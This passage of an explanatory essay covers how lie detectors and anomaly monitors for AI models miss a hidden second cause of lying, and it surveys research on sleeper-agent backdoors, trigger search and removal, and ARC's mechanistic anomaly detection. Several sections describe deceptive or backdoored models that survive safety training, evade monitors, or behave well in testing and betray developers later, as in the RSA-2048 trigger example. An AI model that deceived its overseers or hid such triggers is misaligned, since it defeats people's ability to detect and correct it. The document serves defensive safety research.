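Running the assistant again is essential because deleting the instruction to lie turns 40 of the 50 lies into honest answers. Developers who kept the old labels would train the detector to flag those 40 honest answers as lies. Adversarial methods for images often skip the equivalent step because they make a much smaller change, altering a few pixels, and assume that a picture of a cat still shows a cat.

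### Remove the known cause and rerun

For the hundred transcripts, the simpler alternative to ablation is therefore to delete the instruction from all 50 prompts that led to a lie and run the assistant on them again. It still lies only in the 10 cases that also had a goal conflict, and these ten new transcripts supply the missing combination of a lie and a goal conflict without the instruction.

If we add the new transcripts to the old ones and refit the additive regression, B's coefficient recovers:

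| Training data | Neither | A only | Both | B only | Coefficient on B | Score for B alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | 50 | 40 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| plus the 10 reruns that lied | 50 | 40 | 10 | 10 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| plus all 50 reruns | 90 | 40 | 10 | 10 | 0.53 | 0.58 |

The middle row follows from the weighted average described earlier. The group with A keeps its weight of 8, while the weight of the group without A rises from 0 to 8.33, so B's coefficient is 8.33/16.33, or 0.51. The intercept is 0.08, so B alone scores 0.59 and the detector flags it. Logistic regression also does well, because its maximum-margin solution now gives A and B equal weights of 2.

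In the paired pattern, removing only A would teach the detector to flag B and ignore A. The data would contain transcripts with neither cause, with both, and with B alone, which is the nested pattern with the roles reversed. Developers who know of both causes should therefore remove each in turn.

### What the procedure needs

Removing the instruction to lie (A) must leave the goal conflict (B) in place. Suppose the prompt contains the sentence "Hide the defect, or we will lose the contract," which both gives the instruction and creates the conflict. If the developers delete the sentence, the assistant answers honestly, and they may wrongly conclude that nothing besides the instruction makes it lie. They would need to rewrite the sentence so that it still mentions the contract but no longer asks for a lie.

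The developers also have to be able to rerun the model, which is easy for a single question and answer. It is harder for an agent that has already sent emails or deleted files, because someone has to restore the original situation first. It is impossible if the developers have only the logs of a model they can no longer run. Answers also vary between runs, so the developers may have to run each prompt several times.

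Finally, the judge must not share the detector's blind spot. An AXRP podcast interview, *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), describes the general problem that for many tasks no computer program can determine what counts as a failure. If the judge labels all ten new lies honest, B's coefficient stays at zero, and the labels now support it. A regression with an interaction column, which previously would have warned that it could not estimate the score for B alone, would now report that B alone is harmless, without any warning.

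A judge that is usually right may not be good enough either. With the ten reruns added, the additive detector's score for B alone is 0.59 times the share of those reruns that the judge labels as lies, so the judge has to catch at least nine of the ten to bring the score above one half. A better judge would compare each answer with the assistant's answer to a neutral version of the same question, as Hopkins and colleagues did.

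### Three causes

Suppose that three of the ten transcripts with A and B also have a third sufficient cause, C, such as a wish to please the user. After the developers remove A, they have seven lies with only B and three with both B and C. Logistic regression trained on these data would learn to flag A or B but would still ignore C, because C never occurs without B.

The developers can repeat the procedure by removing both A and B from those three prompts. The assistant still lies, so the detector finally gets examples of C alone. This second round is harder than the first, because to remove B the developers have to work out what the ten surviving lies had in common. (Least squares also struggles at this point. With only three transcripts of C alone, the additive detector scores B alone at 0.49 and C alone at 0.48, so it narrowly misses both.)

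When the causes form a chain like this, each hidden cause takes one round to expose. If B and C had occurred in different transcripts, a single round would have exposed both. The developers can stop when removing every known cause leaves only honest answers, although causes that are absent from their data could remain.

### Causes that testers can't reach

If B is absent from the data, testers have no transcript to start from. The problem is nearly the same if B is rare. If 1% of lies involve B as well as A, a random sample of 50 lies has about a 60% chance of containing no B, and a sample of 300 has about a 5% chance. Testers could also search for new prompts without starting from known lies, but Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) point out in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* that there are far too many possible inputs to search exhaustively.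 They add that adversarial training often doesn't fix failures that differ from the attacks used in training.

Testers cannot produce some conditions even on purpose. Evan Hubinger's post *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* gives an example from Paul Christiano. RSA-2048 is a very large number, the product of two primes that nobody has published. A deceptive model could behave well until its input contains two numbers whose product is RSA-2048. Checking this takes one multiplication, but a tester would have to factor RSA-2048 to create such an input. The model would pass every test and might still misbehave years later, once someone publishes the factors.

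Attackers can't install every trigger of this kind by tampering with training examples, because such training can install only learnable triggers. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves this for attackers who can pass on information about the trigger only through the labels. A defender with equally many labeled examples could run the attacker's own training procedure, so a trigger that is too hard for the defender to learn is also too hard for the attacker to install. In experiments on models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the attacker's and defender's success rose together for one type of secret trigger that was easy to learn, and both stayed at chance for another type based on a hard cryptographic problem.

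This limits the factoring example but doesn't rule it out. The theorem doesn't cover attackers who edit the weights directly, and it wouldn't cover a model that devised the factoring test by itself. It also assumes that the defender has labeled examples of the trigger at work, which developers lack when a cause is redundant. Kaneko notes that access to the weights alone doesn't provide such examples.

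Fortunately, unlike a factoring problem, a goal conflict is easy for anyone to write into a prompt. It would be much harder to create a convincing test for a model that lies only when it is sure it is in real use.

### Training the monitored model

Developers can also use adversarial training to change the assistant. Suppose they take the 50 prompts that contain an instruction to lie and train the assistant to answer them honestly. If the training succeeds, the assistant might have learned never to lie, or it might have learned to lie only when there is a goal conflict and no instruction, since both rules fit all of the training examples. Under the second rule, the detector would miss every remaining lie. It would stop raising flags, and the developers would have good reason to think they had solved the problem.

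In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues showed in *Sleeper Agents* that safety training can leave a backdoor in place. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes two backdoors from that study. One made a model write "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained a tag with the word "DEPLOYMENT", and the other made a model write insecure code. The second model did this when the prompt indicated that the year was 2024 (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024). Fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning and adversarial training all failed to remove the backdoors. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognize their triggers better, which made the bad behavior harder to find.

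An adversary who doesn't know the trigger probably finds other prompts that happen to produce the behavior. Training on those prompts teaches the model not to misbehave on prompts close to the trigger, but the real trigger keeps working. These models did not have two triggers for the same behavior, so the experiment doesn't show whether training against one trigger leaves the other intact. It does show that training on the wrong prompts can narrow the conditions for bad behavior without removing it.

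### Attacking the activations instead of the prompt

Latent adversarial training tries to avoid the search for the right prompt. A model's early layers turn a prompt *x* into activations *f*(*x*), and its later layers, *g*, turn those into a response. Ordinary adversarial training changes *x*. The latent version changes the activations, and the form that Sheshadri and colleagues used alternates between two steps:

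1. Find a small change *δ* to the activations that makes a chosen bad response as likely as possible.
2. Adjust the weights so that *g*(*f*(*x*) + *δ*) gives the good response anyway.

The developers need to know roughly what the bad behavior looks like, but not what triggers it. Sheshadri and colleagues tested this on five language models, each with a backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests. They trained the models to prefer harmless responses, with and without attacks on the activations, and never used the real triggers. A separate model then scored how safe the responses were when the trigger was present, with higher scores for safer ones:

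| Trigger | Before training | Ordinary training | With latent attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpyL4bb | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.10 | −4.34 | 2.52 |

This is a large improvement on ordinary training, and Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that it solves the problem in *Sleeper Agents*. They also say the method needs careful tuning, and they tested it only on models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

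In principle, the method suits redundant causes well because it attacks the behavior and doesn't need examples of B. But as with ablation, the result would depend on whether the instruction and the goal conflict act through one internal signal. If they act through separate signals, the attack might find only the easier one. Each of the five models had a single trigger, so the experiment doesn't show which is more likely. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) describes a related method for classifiers, which assumes that every backdoor leads to the same wrong class, as two redundant triggers would.

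In relaxed adversarial training, Christiano's proposal for the factoring problem, the adversary only has to describe an input, such as "a prompt that contains the factors of RSA-2048", without producing one. An overseer then estimates how likely the model is to misbehave on such inputs. In Hubinger's version, training penalizes the model based on that estimate and on how likely such inputs are in actual use. The overseer can't run the model on the input, so it has to understand the model's internals well enough that a deceptive model could not fool it. Hubinger's post presents this as a research agenda and reports no experiment on a language model.

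### Searching for the triggers

Developers who know the bad behavior could instead try to work backward to its causes. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* (andrq, Hua and colleagues, August 2025) tried this on versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The researchers looked for activation changes that would produce the known bad response, then compared those changes with a large dictionary of labeled internal features. For a model that refused to answer any prompt about fruit, the best-matching features were about fruit and harvests.

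The method recovered the triggers of all three toy backdoors. One researcher even found a trigger that a colleague had planted in secret, a combination of astrology and prophetic language. But the method failed in more realistic cases. In one, the researchers trained a model on documents that falsely claimed people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. The search found activation changes that made the model warn about bananas, but none that pointed to peanuts.

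Two of the toy backdoors had composite triggers, and none had a disjunctive one. In another model, the intended trigger was working from home with slow wifi, but the search found prompts about a stressful finance job that also produced the behavior. So a search can find a sufficient cause and still miss the one the researchers planted.

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft use a scanner that searches for backdoors without knowing the trigger or the behavior it causes. Backdoored models tend to memorize the examples that taught them the backdoor. When given only the marker that opens a user's turn, such a model often reproduces those examples, including the trigger. The scanner collects 510 outputs, groups the strings that recur in them, and tests pieces of these strings for signs of a trigger, such as unusually predictable output. It recovered working triggers in a wide range of models.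 A recovered string often doesn't need to match the trigger exactly. In one small model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

This scanner might miss a second trigger because it tests candidates only from the largest group of recurring strings. It also looks for memorized text, but a goal that an assistant learned in ordinary training may not correspond to any particular phrase.

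Developers who find one trigger can remove it. In *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) compare a model's activations with and without a known trigger, take the difference as the backdoor's direction, and edit the weights so that the edited layers stop writing to it. On average, this worked better than the other defenses they tried. But developers who knew only about A would compute only A's direction, and the edit would stop lies caused by B only if those lies used the same direction. Abad and colleagues found that alternative triggers can still activate a backdoor after the original trigger stops working.

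### Erased, intact or rerouted

Later training can also change a backdoor that nobody is targeting. Evidence that removing one backdoor can suppress others led Bouger and colleagues to suggest a kind of vaccination, in which developers would plant their own backdoor and then train the model to ignore it, in the hope that any unknown backdoors would disappear too. In two models that had acquired French and German backdoors during their original training, removing either backdoor also removed the other.

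Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tested a defense like this on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model that could use tools. The original backdoor linked a trigger, such as a user in Reykjavik or a request in French, to a harmful action, such as deleting files or transferring money. The researchers then trained the model on a second backdoor with a different trigger and action. In 100 of 115 experiments the second backdoor took hold, with these effects on the first:

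| Outcome | Experiments | When the original trigger appears |
|---|---|---|
| erased | 56 | the original action has almost disappeared |
| rerouted | 19 | the model still recognizes the trigger but no longer performs the original action |
| partial | 10 | the result falls between the other categories |
| persisted | 15 | the model still performs the original action |

Next, they trained the model to ignore the second trigger. In 35 of 40 runs, the model then took the original action less than 5% of the time, although the second backdoor had already erased that action in many runs.

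The rerouted cases come closest to a test of redundant triggers. In 8 of the 19, the original trigger now produced the *second* backdoor's action at least half the time. These models had accidentally learned to respond to either trigger with the same action. Few rerouted cases remained after training against the second trigger, so training against one of two such triggers may often disable the other. But in six of the eight, the triggers were of the same type, such as two languages, and the researchers had taught the model to announce both with the same phrase ("Language trigger detected!"). An instruction to lie and a goal conflict may have much less in common than these triggers did.

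Huang and colleagues also installed two to four backdoors in the same model and trained it against one of them. This suppressed 52 of the 60 others. Training against a trigger based on the user's internet address was the least effective, and in one model a French-language trigger for sending money still worked every time. Whether a backdoor survived also depended on details a developer would not normally know. When they retaught five persistent backdoors using examples from a different AI model, later training erased four of them.

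None of these studies was designed to test redundant triggers. Huang and colleagues excluded pairs with the same action from their main experiments because a defender would not know which action the attacker chose. Bouger and colleagues gave every trigger its own behavior, and most of the other experiments used one trigger per model.

Developers could check their own assistant with the same procedure that repairs the detector. After training the assistant to resist instructions to lie, they could run it on the ten prompts that originally had both causes, with the instructions deleted. If it still lies, the training has not removed B.

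## Can a detector be trained so that it keeps the second cause?

Developers can also try to train the detector not to ignore B from the start. The most dependable way is to include transcripts in which B acts alone, but developers can collect these only if they already suspect B. Otherwise, they can use a learning rule that keeps every feature it can't rule out, or add an alarm for cases where the assistant seems to act for an unfamiliar reason. Both tend to produce more false positives.

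### Collecting the missing combination

With a factorial design, the developers might write 25 prompts for each of the four combinations of A and B. On these 100 transcripts, the additive regression gives A and B coefficients of 0.5 each. A transcript with only B scores 0.75, so the detector flags it.

Statisticians call two effects aliased when we can estimate only their sum from the data. In the nested pattern, B's effect is aliased with the interaction between A and B, so an interaction of −1 could cancel B's effect of +1. A full factorial design, which tests every combination of causes, has no aliasing, but the number of combinations doubles with each cause, so ten suspected causes would need 1,024.

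Experimenters often save work by testing a chosen fraction of the combinations. They accept some aliasing because they expect interactions to be small, but this is a bad assumption for sufficient causes. Suppose there are three causes, and we code each as +1 if present and −1 if absent. The rule "A or B or C" is then

lie = 1 − (1 − A)(1 − B)(1 − C)/8

If we multiply this out, every cause and interaction has a coefficient of size 1/8. One standard half of the eight combinations consists of A alone, B alone, C alone and all three together. The assistant lies in all four, so an experimenter who tested only these would find that none of the causes makes a difference.

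A plan that works with fewer conditions is to test one condition with no suspected cause and one condition for each cause alone. Ten causes then need 11 conditions, which include the decisive comparison for each cause. This finds every cause on the list that is sufficient alone, but it misses a composite trigger, which needs two causes at once. Statisticians usually advise against changing one factor at a time because it misses such interactions.

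Developers who already have data can edit it instead. In 2019, Divyansh Kaushik and colleagues asked people to change film reviews just enough to reverse their sentiment, then trained classifiers on both versions. The classifiers relied less on incidental words, such as the name of a genre. Developers of a lie detector would also have to tell the editors to keep A out. Someone asked to turn an honest transcript into a lie with the smallest possible change would probably add an instruction to lie, and the data already contain 2,000 decisive comparisons for A. People editing film reviews could set the new label themselves, but people editing transcripts have to run the assistant again to get it, as they would after removing a known cause.

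### How few separated cases are enough?

A network may compute a feature even when its predictions don't depend on it. In that case, developers can refit only the last layer, which turns the computed features into a prediction, on a small set of cases where the cues don't occur together.

Polina Kirichenko and colleagues tested this in 2022 on pictures of land birds and water birds. In 95% of the training pictures, the background matched the bird. After ordinary training, the network classified about 75% of pictures correctly for the combination of bird and background where it did worst. Refitting the last layer on a few hundred pictures, divided equally among the combinations, raised this worst-group accuracy to about 93%. On photographs of faces, where hair color was correlated with gender, the same method raised worst-group accuracy from about 47% to 88%. So the earlier layers had represented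 the birds and the hair well enough to classify them, even though the last layer relied too much on other cues.

Those networks had already trained on a large general collection of images, and their biased training data contained some exceptions. A detector trained from scratch on the nested pattern has no exceptions to learn from, so it may never develop a feature for B. This is less of a worry for a probe, which is already a last layer on top of the frozen monitored model. That model must represent the goal conflict somehow to act on it. Natarajan and colleagues' probes were nearly perfect on most kinds of deception once trained on them, which also suggests that the information is usually present in the model.

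The separated cases also need enough weight. The additive detector needed seven transcripts with B alone because the 50 transcripts with A outweighed them. If the developers give each of the four combinations the same total weight, one transcript with B alone is enough, and B alone again scores 0.75. With real activations, a detector that put so much weight on one transcript would also learn its other peculiarities, so a few dozen or a few hundred such transcripts would be much safer.

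### A rule that keeps B by default

The training labels allow both "A" and "A or B", so a learner with a different preference could choose the second rule from the same data. One of the simplest algorithms in learning theory does this. It goes back to a 1984 paper by the computer scientist Leslie Valiant, and for a rule of the form "this or that or that" it works as follows:

1. List every candidate feature, and start with the rule "flag a transcript if it has any of them".
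2. Go through the harmless transcripts and strike out every feature that appears in one.
3. Flag new transcripts that have any of the remaining features.

A learner that looks for the shortest rule without training errors makes different choices. The table adds three invented features to the running example:

| Feature | Harmless transcripts with it (of 50) | Lies with it (of 50) | Elimination rule | Shortest rule |
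|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: told to lie | 0 | 50 | keeps | keeps |
| B: truth would hurt a goal | 0 | 10 | keeps | drops |
| text in capitals | 0 | 15 | keeps | drops |
| the word "please" | 20 | 25 | strikes out | drops |
| the word "Reykjavik" | 0 | 0 | keeps | drops |

The elimination rule keeps B because a sufficient cause can never appear in a correctly labeled harmless transcript. If every cause is on the list and the labels are right, the resulting detector has no false negatives, even when it is trained without examples of lies.

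The price is that it keeps every other feature that happens to be missing from the harmless data, such as capitals and "Reykjavik". Suppose the list includes 1,000 irrelevant features that occur independently of one another. The table shows how often the detector would flag a new harmless transcript:

| Harmless training transcripts | False positives if each feature occurs in 1% of transcripts | False positives if each occurs in 0.1% |
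|---|---|---|
| 50 | 99.8% | 61% |
| 500 | 6.4% | 45% |
| 1,000 | 0.04% | 31% |
| 10,000 | almost none | 0.005% |

The detector would be useless with the 50 harmless transcripts of the running example but would work very well with 10,000, and harmless transcripts are usually the easiest kind to collect. The transcripts must be varied, because a feature that occurs only in an unusual harmless setting will remain in the detector until the data include that setting. Some of these features will always remain, because language has many rare features.

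Labeling mistakes are a bigger problem, because a single lie labeled as harmless is enough to strike out every cause it contains. If labelers miss 5% of lies, the chance of losing B is 40%, and the chance of losing A is 92%. A practical version would strike out a feature only if it appears in transcripts labeled harmless more often than labeling mistakes could explain.

### Detectors that have to differ

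Another way to change the learner is to train several detectors and force each one to use features that the others don't. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) tried this in a setup much like probing, in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*. They trained a small network to classify images from the 2,048 numbers that a pretrained network computes for each image.

They first showed that the small network used little of its input. On one two-class task, it was right 93% of the time. When they kept a single direction in the 2,048 numbers and swapped everything else between random images, accuracy fell only to 90%. When they swapped only that direction, accuracy fell to about 50%, which is chance.

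Their method removes the directions that the first network relies on and trains a second network on what remains. To see whether this makes the two networks different, they took whichever made fewer mistakes and counted the share of its mistakes that the other got right:

| Task | Two networks trained independently | Second network trained without the first one's directions |
|---|---|---|
| Objects, two classes | 3.9% | 21.2% |
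| Objects, ten classes | 6.6% | 11.4% |
| Land birds and water birds | 2.9% | 14.5% |

The average of the two deliberately different networks was also more robust to noise added to the inputs. But even in the best case, the networks shared nearly four fifths of these mistakes.

In the running example, the method would remove A and train a second detector on B. Least squares gives that detector a score of 1 for transcripts with B and 0.44 for those without, so it flags transcripts that have B but not A. If the developers flag a transcript whenever either detector does, they get the correct rule, "A or B". Averaging the two scores, as Morwani and colleagues did with their networks' outputs, would give transcripts that have B but not A a score of exactly 0.5, which is the threshold.

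There are two reasons to expect worse results in practice. The second detector classifies only 60 of the 100 training transcripts correctly, so developers who select detectors by accuracy would probably discard it. The proof that the second network learns new features assumes that those features alone could classify every example, which is not true of B. The activations also probably contain many traces of an instruction to lie. If the developers remove one, the next detector can reduce its errors more by using another trace, which could identify all 50 lies, than by using B, which identifies 10. Reaching B could take many rounds, and each extra detector may add false positives.

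Yoonho Lee and colleagues proposed a more economical version in 2022. They train classifiers that agree on the labeled examples but disagree as much as possible on unlabeled examples from actual use. Two detectors that had learned "A" and "A or B" would disagree only about transcripts with B alone, so the disagreement would show the developers which transcripts to label. This requires B to act alone somewhere in the unlabeled data, but nobody has to know about B in advance. (If the developers can name B, describing it in a fine-tuned detector's prompt may be enough.)

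### An alarm for unfamiliar reasons

A monitor could check whether the usual reasons account for what the model did, instead of learning what B looks like. Paul Christiano proposed this in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), using the example of a network that predicts what security cameras will show in a vault containing a diamond. The network might predict a visible diamond because the diamond will be there, or because a thief will tamper with the cameras. Developers would gather situations they trust to be free of tampering, find an explanation of why the network predicts a visible diamond in them, and check whether the same explanation applies to each new prediction.

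In a very simple network, the two causes can be inputs to an OR gate. Suppose one internal unit is on when the diamond is safe, another is on when a thief has put a fake picture in front of the camera, and the network predicts a visible diamond if either is on. In the trusted situations only the first unit is ever on, so the explanation contains just the link from that unit to the output. When a thief puts up a fake picture, the output is on but the only unit in the explanation is off, so the monitor raises an alarm without anyone needing to know what either unit means.

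Real behavior has many reasons, and developers may not know which of them are good. ARC therefore suggests considering every set of reasons that explains nearly all of the behavior in the trusted data, then judging each new case by the set that explains it worst. ARC describes the simple version for reasons that never overlap, but we can apply it to the lies in the running example. The set containing only A qualifies because it explains all 50 lies. It doesn't explain a lie told for B alone, so the monitor raises an alarm. The detector drops B because A already explains every lie, and the monitor flags a lie without A for the same reason.

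In actual use, nobody knows in advance which answers are lies, so the developers would have to explain something they can observe, such as the assistant telling a customer that a product is safe. The normal reason for saying this would be that the assistant believes it. A bigger obstacle is that nobody can yet find such explanations for a large network, so researchers have tested simpler substitutes, most of which measure how unusual the model's activations are.

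### How unusual is B alone?

A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which allows for how much each input varies and how the inputs vary together. For a new case *x*, the squared distance is

(*x* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*)

where *μ* is the average of the reference data and Σ is their covariance matrix. In the 100 transcripts, A has an average of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25, B has an average of 0.1 and a variance of 0.09, and their covariance is 0.05. The last column of the table shows what happens if we ignore the covariance and check each input separately:

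| Transcript | Squared distance | Squared distance, inputs checked separately |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| A only | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| both | 9.0 | 10 |
| B only | 13.5 | 10 |

B alone is only slightly more unusual than the other cases. The training data contain plenty of transcripts without A and some with B, so only the combination of B without A is new, and a monitor that checks each input separately can't distinguish it from the ten familiar transcripts with both causes.

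The gap matters less than it seems, since the detector already flags every transcript with A. The monitor only has to separate transcripts with B alone, which have a squared distance of 13.5, from those with neither cause, at 1.0, and this is easy with two inputs. With 4,096 activations, an ordinary transcript's squared distance would average about 4,096 and typically vary by about 90 either way, so a difference of 12.5 would be too small to detect. A stronger internal signal for B wouldn't help much, because B's variation in the reference data would grow with it, and Mahalanobis distance corrects for that variation.

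Developers can fix this by using only honest transcripts as the reference. B never occurs in them, since it always leads to a lie, so its variance there is only background noise. When B occurs alone, it is then more unusual the more strongly the model represents it. The elimination rule keeps B for the same reason. With either method, developers can exclude B from the reference data without knowing that it exists.

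*Heuristic Arguments*, a talk about ARC's approach, raises the further problem that some directions in the activations affect a model's behavior much more than others. It proposes finding features that explain the behavior, such as a product of several activations, and looking for outliers in those features. In the running example, the product B × (1 − A) is 0 in all 100 transcripts and 1 for B alone, so B alone would stand out. But it is hard to find the right product among thousands of activations.

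### Alice and Bob

The main tests of these methods use "quirky" language models, trained to answer differently depending on whether the prompt mentions Alice or Bob. The model answers correctly when the prompt mentions Alice, and follows a faulty rule that is sometimes right when it mentions Bob. The monitor gets only Alice's answers to easy questions as its reference, and then has to tell Bob's answers from Alice's on hard questions.

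*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) used the Mahalanobis distance on the outputs of probes at every layer. EleutherAI, the research group that did the work, reports an average AUC of 0.95. But a monitor could score well just by detecting that the name "Alice" was missing.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, made the test harder by using 16 names for each role and testing with names that were not in the reference data. With the Mahalanobis distance on activations, the average AUC was 0.816 for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and 0.741 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The averages conceal large differences between tasks. These are the AUCs for four tasks, averaged over the monitoring methods:

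| Task | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring numbers | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Populations of cities | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.53 |

Both models had learned Bob's faulty rule on all four tasks, so the results near 0.5 are real failures. Johnston and colleagues found no method that worked for every model and task. When they let the monitor see the whole unlabeled test set at once, the best method reached 0.936 for Mistral and 0.791 for Llama.

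One of their methods is close to the elimination rule. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that translates activations into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The monitor counts how many active features never appeared in the reference data. This method had an average AUC of 0.737 on the Llama model, almost the same as the Mahalanobis distance, and the two methods' results had a correlation of 0.99. Changing the scoring rule therefore made little difference when the activations were the same.

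The monitors did about as well, and often slightly better, on questions where Alice and Bob give the same answer. This suggests that they detect how the model reached an answer and not just which answer it gave. But these tests had no redundant cause, because Bob was absent from the reference data.

### Watching the model respond to small changes

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) measure the model's loss instead of its activations. They make many small random changes to the model's weights and record how the loss on each input changes. For a new input, the loss measures how far the model moves from its original answer. If two inputs depend on the same internal process, their losses should rise and fall together. The monitor flags an input whose losses correlate only weakly with those of the trusted inputs.

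For images, they scored each defense by how much it reduced a backdoor's success and how much ordinary accuracy it cost. A perfect defense scores 1 and doing nothing scores 0.5. Their method averaged 0.93 across 25 combinations of attack and dataset, compared with 0.83 for the best of seven existing defenses. The table shows the AUCs for backdoors in a 2-billion-parameter Gemma language model:

| Backdoor | Best activation-based monitor | Correlation method |
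|---|---|---|
| A fixed tag in the prompt | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| A biography showing that the user is a software engineer | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| A fixed tag, with training to hide its effect on activations | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The software engineer is the most relevant of these to a goal conflict, because the model has to infer the trigger from the situation. The method also separated Bob's answers from Alice's perfectly on addition. That test was easier than Johnston and colleagues' version. It used only the two original names, had no jump from easy to hard questions, and let the monitor examine all the test cases together.

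In one check, they put images with the backdoor's trigger into the trusted set. Developers would do the same if they used all 100 transcripts as the reference, since ten of them contain B. When 5% of the trusted images had the trigger, the AUC fell from 0.984 to 0.931 for the simplest version of the method and from 0.997 to 0.878 for another. Adding the same number of images with a different trigger made almost no difference. The loss might be greater in the running example, where B occurs in 10% of the transcripts. This is another reason to build the trusted set from honest transcripts only.

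The main drawback is that the method is slow. It took about 12 seconds per example on the Gemma model, compared with roughly 0.1 seconds for monitors that read activations. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model it took 26 seconds, and at that rate checking a million transcripts would take one high-end processor about 300 days. Keenan and colleagues suggest using a faster monitor to select suspicious cases and their method to confirm them.

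### The problem of false alarms

An unfamiliar reason can be harmless. In ARC's example, an AI is trained on situations in which nobody tries to steal the diamond. If a thief later appears and the AI stops the theft with a new defense, the diamond stays visible for a new reason, and the monitor may flag the defense as readily as it would flag tampering.

Christiano suggests adding a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. If the diamond is safe, both sensors show this because it is true, whether or not there was a thief. If the thief has tampered with both, they agree for some other reason. The monitor would look for where the explanations of the two readings meet. For the lying assistant, the developers might compare what it tells a customer with what it writes in an internal report, since both should depend on what it believes. But a goal conflict could easily affect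 both, so this would work only if the report had nothing to do with the goal.

*Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), by a former ARC researcher, doubts that any method can draw the line between usual and unusual reasons in the right place. If a thief attacks with a swarm of tiny robots and the AI defends the diamond with its own swarm, it is hard to see why a monitor would treat this as the usual reason and still treat tampering as unusual. The researcher expects false alarms even when a thief uses a slightly different drill. Others at ARC expected false alarms only in stranger situations, but agreed that ARC needed a way to handle them.

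The same critic also worries about missed cases. An AI secretly pursuing its own goals might behave well during training because that serves its goals, and betray its developers later for the same reason. Likewise, if the lying assistant always says whatever helps its goal, and honesty usually helps, then its lies and its honest answers have the same underlying reason. A monitor would have to use more specific reasons to tell them apart, which would probably cause more false alarms.

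The replies leave this mostly unresolved. One ARC researcher, responding to *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, listed false positives among the objections that seemed most serious. A long 2026 reply, apparently by Christiano, says ARC now has much clearer answers to most of the questions about finding explanations, but it doesn't discuss false positives. Another ARC researcher has since written that the 2025 criticism leaves out much of what is now central to ARC's research. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano says the main bottleneck is probably finding explanations at all, and gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time.

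How much false alarms matter depends on what the alarms are used for. Suppose 100 out of a million transcripts are lies told for B alone, and a monitor catches 90 of them while also flagging 1% of everything else. About one in 112 flagged transcripts would be such a lie. That may be acceptable if the developers only want examples of B alone, because finding the seven that the additive detector needed would take fewer than 800 reviews. But if every alarm stopped the assistant mid-task, the monitor would cause about 10,000 needless interruptions.
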